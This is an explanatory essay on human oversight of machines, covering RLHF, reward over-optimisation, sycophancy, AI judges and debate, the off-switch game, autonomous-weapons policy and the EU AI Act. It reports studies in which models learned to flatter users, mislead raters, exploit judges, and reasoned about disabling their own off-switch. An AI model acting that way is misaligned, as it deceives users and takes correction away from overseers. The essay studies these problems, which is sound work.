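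Wiener concluded in 1960 that if a machine's actions are too fast or irrevocable for people to correct, they should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". But it is hard to be sure. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He could have added that his son must not die, but the money might then have come as compensation for his wife's death. Wiener saw the same weakness in failsafe devices, which protect only against dangers that somebody has recognised.

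Human feedback seems able to give a machine the right purpose because nobody has to state the whole purpose in advance. Wiener pointed out that when people check the results along the way, the feedback "goes through us", so we can turn back before it is too late. Feedback can correct the purpose itself as well as how the machine pursues it. For example, a passenger who asked a self-driving car for the fastest route can ask for a safer one when she finds herself on a cliff road.

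Wiener also suggested how a machine could learn a purpose that nobody can write down. To improve at translation, a machine needs some test of a good translation. One test is to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second machine translate it back, then compare the result with the original. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. For example, two machines that left the English unchanged would pass it. He preferred to have the human critic in his translation system teach the machine through exercises. In time the machine might learn enough to work without the critic, except perhaps for a refresher course.

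### Teaching by comparison

AI companies now do something similar, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early version, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. People can often recognise a good result even when they can't define one, and RLHF relies on this.

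*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages of training for language models. First, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Next, people called raters compare answers to the same question, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that score well.

Suppose somebody asks an AI whether to put her savings into a café. Answer A warns that the rent is too high for the expected sales, and answer B calls the plan inspiring. With rA and rB for their scores, the reward model predicts the raters' choice by this formula:

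P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is two points and the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 88% of the time. A one-point gap gives 73%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

A computer fits the reward model by adjusting it until it makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 88 out of 100 raters preferred answer A to answer B, the best fit scores A about two points higher than B. The reward model takes the text of an answer as input, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

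In the last stage, the AI writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This feedback loop no longer goes through people. The raters judged a sample of answers, and the reward model imitates their judgement for the rest.

### High scores and good answers

The mechanism works up to a point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), training an AI on a reward model's scores at first produced summaries that people liked better. With further training the summaries got worse, until a higher score tended to mean a worse summary. On ordinary summaries, the reward model agreed with human raters almost as often as they agreed with each other, which was in only about 67% of comparisons. But it had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and the training pushed the AI's summaries out of that range.

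One cause of such over-optimisation is that a search for high scores also finds the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a thousand answers are equally good, but each score is off by a random amount. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error in its favour.

To measure the effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human raters. Its choices trained smaller reward models, and the AI learned from those. This allowed them to compare the score that the AI was chasing with the "true" score from the large model. When the AI wrote several answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the true score followed this curve:

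true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the AI's answers have moved from where they started, while α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the true score climbs to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues observed that simple random errors would slow the rise in the true score but not reverse it, so the reward models probably also made other kinds of error.

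More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from M comparisons when training may move the AI's answers by at most K (roughly the square of d):

largest gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41%. If K is larger than log M, letting the AI move further doesn't raise the limit and risks making its answers worse. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

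Both experiments used a model in place of people, so they measured only how badly a reward model copies its teacher. They did not account for the possibility that the teacher prefers the wrong answer.

### Flattery

People often prefer the wrong answer if it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. The 1,604 participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering AI more.

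Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a constant habit. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that calls the café plan inspiring, the formula gives it a lead of 0.4 points. An AI that learns only to score as high as possible will give that answer every time, even though 40% of raters wanted the warning. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned scores from that of the training method.

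OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

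Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to follow the users' response, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

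Human feedback probably helped cause the problem, but it also exposed it. A thumbs-up records whether somebody liked one answer at the time, while the testers were reacting to how the model behaved in general. The case meets Wiener's condition for turning back, because a company can replace a model within days, although it can't take back advice that users have already followed.

### Raters who cannot check the work

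A rater may also approve a wrong answer because she can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge an AI's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the AI better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. Convincing answers earned higher rewards whether or not they were right, so the AI learned to mislead people even though nobody had set out to train it to.

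Some work is hard to check no matter how long the rater takes, because the text of an answer does not show how the AI produced it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether the AI had followed its instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses in which it had followed them. The study was small and the task was deliberately difficult, so it shows that raters can fail completely but not how often they do.

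Even when raters can check an answer, they may have no firm opinion about it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the chosen answer was secretly swapped for the rejected one before they explained. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, though some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which was wrong, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of a considered preference. It doesn't show that the choices themselves were wrong, because the swaps came after the choices.

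Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this uncertainty can change what an AI learns. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A company could look for such problems by measuring how much its raters agree, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers did not report rater agreement.

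Bad ratings are also hard to notice. When Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of the training data, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Swapping them in half of the data removed all information about people's preferences. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was then no better than picking one at random. The highest score still rose as the number of answers grew, so a company that watched only that score would think its AI was improving.

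### Principles and assisted judges

One response to unreliable human raters is to have an AI do the rating, guided by written principles. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write the principles and an AI judge uses them to choose between two answers. This is much cheaper than human rating, and anybody can read the principles and dispute them. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a biased or overconfident AI judge also distorts the machine's aim.

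Written principles also need somebody to check whether the AI follows them. In April 2025, OpenAI's published principles explicitly discouraged flattery, but the company had no test for it before release, so it released an update that flattered users.

AI judges also have weaknesses. Wu told 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine corrected the error almost every time. But when Wu openly pressed models to change their answers, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

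Another response is to keep people as judges but give them help from AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, who chose between two statements about little-known science and technology. The table shows how often the participants chose correctly.

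| Arrangement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people, while the single adviser, which resembles ordinary RLHF, did not. Still, 57.6% is a modest result, since guessing would give 50%. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. When people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

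Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with another AI as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge that cannot check claims seems likely to gain little from hearing more of them.

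Training an AI on a judge's verdicts is also different from helping the judge in an experiment, because the AI can learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate produces less of this exploitation than ordinary AI feedback does. They also mention another experiment in which the debaters learned to fool the judge.

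People could instead check the AI judge's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), a panel of three AI agents rated teaching videos, and experts reviewed the ratings after researchers planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they spotted an error, they often didn't change their own rating of the video.

### The off-switch game

Since none of these methods guarantees the right purpose, people need to be able to stop a machine that has the wrong one. But whatever its goal, a machine has a reason to resist being stopped. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a simple game in which the machine has a reason to leave its off-switch alone.

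A machine is designed to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain whether the action it is considering would be. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

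acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring to a perfect human = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A human with perfect judgement allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so by deferring to her the machine keeps the gain and avoids the loss. It leaves the off switch alone because her decision is evidence of what she wants. If a faulty switch shut the machine down at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the machine would do better to disable the switch.

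Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar simplification.

deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting at once as long as 6 − 10e is more than 2, so it stops paying when the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. In this example 40% is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same sums for a more confident machine show that this is no coincidence:

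| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine defers to a human only if the human is wrong less often than the machine expects to be. Sometimes that is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But an overconfident machine will ignore people just when it most needs correcting. Designers could make the machine less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

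The result depends on several assumptions. The machine must be trying to serve the human and be unsure only about what she wants. She must know what is good for her and usually choose it. The game consists of one decision, and waiting carries no penalty. The human's decision is the machine's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

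The game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has code that works on only one version, and she doesn't know which. The four possible cases are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

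| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth (5 − 1)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the AI sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and it fully shares her interests. If the AI could tell her everything it knows, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited communication channel between the AI and the user can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel.

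Designers could also try to make the machine defer by giving it separate safety goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds such goals to the machine's task, including one for keeping the off-switch working. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach does not require the machine to be unsure what people want. Someone still has to define a working off-switch, and a machine that follows the definition literally would also follow any mistake in it.

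An AI trained by RLHF may not fit the original game very well. A reward model typically gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and training treats this score as the purpose itself. A reward model that also estimated its uncertainty would be closer to the machine in the game, but that machine would still have to interpret what people do. If someone presses the off-switch, either the machine's action was bad or the person made a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. A designer therefore has to decide beforehand how far the machine should trust the person at the switch.

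## Does requiring a human decision keep control and responsibility with people?

In the off-switch game, the machine has to estimate how far to rely on the person at the switch. Lawmakers and armies often prefer a rule that doesn't depend on the machine's estimate and requires a person to make certain decisions, or at least to be able to stop the machine, however good the machine becomes. Supporters of such rules want the machine's conduct to match what people intend and want somebody to answer for the results, but a rule can achieve one of these aims without the other.

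### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The American directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement leaves room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, whose meaning can change with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Human judgement means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. American policy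 does not ban such weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. An officer who sends one into a valley for an hour to destroy tanks may therefore have exercised appropriate judgement without knowing which tank it will hit.

Several of the directive's other conditions concern feedback. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions off. But one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could fight where radio links are poor or jammed. Without a link, the operator gets no feedback and can't send a stop command, so people have to make all the judgements before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as requiring commanders and operators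 to stay able to understand, intervene in and override the system, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that has lost contact.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they shoot only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. A person could not approve each shot at a barrage of missiles in time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress.

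Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 version of the directive, which replaced one from 2012, missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Five days later, the Senate's armed services committee finished a draft law that would keep the phrase and specify in more detail what it requires. Operators would need a way to intervene, a fail-safe that gives them manual control, and adequate monitoring data. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Liang considered the draft's path through Congress uncertain.

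According to Liang, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. The countries' latest conference ended on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding.

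The positions in the table come from JURIST and from Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

| Country or group | Position in Geneva |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines and five more years of talks |
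| Russia | Existing law of war already covers these weapons |
| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But decisions under the convention need consensus, so any country can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the consensus rule weakened the text. Løvold supports a treaty, so he is not a neutral witness. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

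Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that the next stage should establish which weapons international law forbids and which it allows under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so whether the outcome was a step forward depends on Russia and the United States accepting then what they refused in 2026.

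The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that people who use these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

Armies may already have used such weapons. Campaigners told reporters in Geneva that armies had used or at least tested them in Ukraine and Gaza. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 against retreating fighters the year before, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel's wording leaves unclear whether a person picked the targets. In 2023 New Scientist, citing the company that made the drones, reported that Ukrainian Saker Scout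 drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. More commonly, a pilot chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is worst. Under the American directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

These reports contain little evidence, and better ones will be hard to get because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. A treaty that required a human decision would therefore also need records like those in the Senate draft, and countries willing to show them to others.

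### A stop button by law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include programs for screening job applicants, assessing credit and helping to decide asylum claims. The Act does not cover military systems.

Under the article, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. She must also stay aware of the risk of automation bias. A separate article obliges organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

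Most of this describes what Baum and Laux call a switch. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, may produce its ranking by default as long as somebody can overrule it. The law requires a gate only when a system identifies a person at a distance from a face or other bodily feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

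Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already had to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

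Article 14 is more specific than the American directive about what the person needs, and its list resembles Wiener and Ashby's: information, understanding and a way to intervene. But it does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. An overseer may still approve everything, even if the company supplies the stop button, the manual and the warning about automation bias.

### Tracking and tracing

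In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

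Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. This is deliberate, because pressing a button doesn't guarantee control over anything that matters, and a person can also control something well through its design.

A case from the Iraq war shows how the conditions work. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly planes, probably because its equipment had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

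A person made the decision, but tracking failed. The people who built and deployed the battery wanted it to stop enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, whereas the system responded to a flight path and a missing signal. The inquiry found that the system's criteria were too broad because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of the threats expected from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

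Tracing is less clear. The soldiers who fired were fully trained, but their training emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms. Whoever set the criteria may have known how broad they were, but was not there. The inquiry listed several contributing causes, including the training, the rules for opening fire and the way commanders had organised the airspace. If nobody involved understood how those factors would combine, tracing failed too, even though it is known who pressed the button.

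To fix the problem, the army would have had to narrow the criteria, train the crew on false alarms and make a commander responsible for understanding both. Another approval step would have added little. By the same reasoning, a fully autonomous weapon could in principle meet both conditions, so the theory is less useful to campaigners than its name suggests.

The theory's weakest point is the word "relevant". The reasons of a commander, a soldier and a civilian under the flight path can conflict, and an engineer cannot learn from the theory whose reasons should count or how reliably the system must respond to them. The two conditions are useful for locating a failure afterwards, but less useful to a government judging, before a war, whether a weapon meets them.

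### The officer who did not believe the satellites

The most famous example used to argue for requiring a human decision is that of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. On the night of 26 September 1983, his computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had found nothing. He was right, and sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

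Petrov had what Article 14 requires. He understood the system, partly because he was an engineer as well as an officer, and he had a second source of information and the authority to disagree. He later said he had never been certain. He could not have launched anything himself, and other people came between his report and a Soviet response, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

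It is also a single case of human judgement correcting a machine, and people remember it because it ended well. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might, and the captain decided to fire. The system's data could have corrected the crew's mistake.

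Requiring a person to decide does not ensure that the person has accurate information. Petrov could check the satellites against the radar because they detected missiles in different ways. Such an independent source may be harder to find today. In September 2026 CNN reported on false military intelligence that AI had generated. If an officer receives an invented report, and his other reports draw on the same program or documents, he has nothing independent to check it against. He can follow every rule about human judgement and still order an attack on the wrong building.

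### Green's critique, and a case for the requirement

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them rely on people to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show they mostly can't do.

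His second objection is that the policies can do harm. A government may adopt a program that it would otherwise have rejected, because it believes that an official will catch the errors. Suppose officials working by hand wrongly refuse 30 of every 1,000 benefit claims, and a new program would wrongly refuse 50. The agency adopts the program on condition that an official reviews each refusal, and the official catches a fifth of the mistakes. Forty people still lose benefits they are owed, ten more than before, although the official corrected ten errors and the agency can truthfully say that a person made every decision. (The figures are invented.)

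Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and offer evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use it.

This is a strong objection to relying on the requirement alone, but it doesn't show that governments should drop it, because institutions fail too. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous weapons, yet Liang notes that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If reviewers approve a bad weapon, the person who must authorise each attack is the last one who can stop it.

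The best case for requiring a human decision rests partly on the limit it places on how many decisions can be made. If an officer must spend five minutes on each target, ten officers can approve at most 960 targets in an eight-hour day. An army that wants to attack 10,000 in a day has to find about a hundred officers or visibly break the rule. Knight Capital's router had no such limit. This argument does not assume that people judge better than machines, because the limit holds even if the officers are mediocre judges, provided that they actually spend the five minutes.

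People can also refuse orders. A government that orders a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may disobey, warn the victims or testify later. Machines that carry out such orders remove this obstacle. The obstacle is unreliable, because soldiers have obeyed terrible orders throughout history, but it doesn't depend on a testing office or on anybody having foreseen the order.

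The American government, however, has argued that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, requiring a human decision could lead to more deaths. Whether it does depends partly on whether the person and the machine make different mistakes. An officer who can observe the target independently may catch some of the machine's errors, even if she makes more errors overall, but one who sees only the machine's information will tend to repeat them. The requirement is therefore most useful when there is time to look, the person has independent information, and the action can't be undone. It is least useful for a ship under missile attack, a case in which the American directive relaxes its review.

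### Who takes the blame?

Requiring a human decision also gives the public somebody to blame, who may have had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technical system and the company behind it.

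One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system ordered the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The light showed the command instead of its result, so they had no feedback on the valve's actual position. Blame still fell heavily on the operators.

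Sometimes the person who takes the blame for a machine's failure has also done something wrong. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about the well-known tendency of such drivers to stop watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

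In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility (the duties an organisation gives a person) from causal responsibility (the person's actual influence on what happens). The safety driver's role was to prevent every collision, but her causal responsibility depended on how much warning she had, what the car did by itself, and how well a person can watch a road for hours when almost nothing goes wrong.

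People's own sense of responsibility also depends on how much choice they have. After the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they were morally responsible for what happened. Those to whom the simulated AI system had left only one action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two actions rather than six made no significant difference.

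This suggests that a designer can remove many bad options without making the overseer feel like a bystander. It also suggests that a company could keep its overseer feeling responsible just by leaving her a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against this, and think such pseudo-choices should not count as oversight under the EU's AI Act.

The last round of the experiment shows that people's sense of responsibility can differ from their actual control. The experimenters had arranged for the drone to crash whatever people did, so that everyone would experience a failure before filling in the questionnaire. Participants with six actions were no more able to prevent that crash than those with one, but they felt more responsible. The participants did not know the crash was unavoidable, and they may also have been thinking of earlier rounds. They were amateurs watching videos with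 nothing at stake, so professionals might react differently.

The people who felt less responsible did not blame the developer more. It is unclear whether they blamed the AI more, because the paper's summary reports no change but its detailed results show a difference between having one action and having six. If they didn't, they felt less responsible without holding anyone else they were asked about more responsible.

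### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer wanted a number for causal responsibility. They argue that policies about keeping humans in the loop can mislead, because a person's share in the outcome is often low even when the person performs major functions. Their measure compares two amounts of uncertainty, both expressed as entropy:

operator's share = uncertainty about the outcome once the machine's advice is known ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

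Suppose a machine advises "attack" half the time and "don't attack" the other half, and the operator follows either kind of advice 95% of the time. Overall, attacking and not attacking are then equally common, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Somebody who has seen the advice is much less uncertain, because only the 5% chance of disobedience remains:

−0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

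The operator contributes about 0.29 of the uncertainty in the outcome, and the machine's advice accounts for the rest.

| How often the operator follows the advice | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

An operator who always agrees with the machine scores zero, even if a regulation describes her as the person who decides. The score is useful for finding people whose decision-making role is only formal, and a company could calculate it from its records without asking staff how carefully they read.

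An operator can score highly on this measure without exercising any judgement. The operator in the last row of the table, who tosses a coin and ignores the machine, gets the highest possible score because random disobedience makes the outcome less predictable, which the measure counts as a human contribution. An operator who overrules the machine in exactly the 5% of cases where it is wrong scores 0.29, and so does one who overrules it in a random 5%, although the first prevents every mistake and the second adds new ones. If the machine is nearly always right, a careful operator will nearly always agree with it and score close to zero, even though she would have caught a serious error had there been one.

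The score also depends on how often the machine gives each kind of advice. If it advised an attack only 1% of the time, an operator who still went against each kind of advice 5% of the time would score about 0.89 instead of 0.29, and most of the attacks would be ones the machine had not advised.

Douer and Meyer designed the measure to describe influence, and it can still do that. A person who attacks at random is still responsible for the attacks. But the rules require more than influence, so an army or a company would also have to check whether the operator was right to disagree with the advice, for example by planting known errors in it.

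The measure is also an average over many decisions, while Petrov's case concerned a decision on one night. An officer who passed on every ordinary report from the satellites and rejected a single false alarm would have a share close to zero. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores timing and assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable, known way. They recommend it for comparing designs before anyone builds them, and advise caution about the figures where there are too few observations to estimate the probabilities. There are very few observations for nuclear alarms.

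## How do people supervise AI agents?

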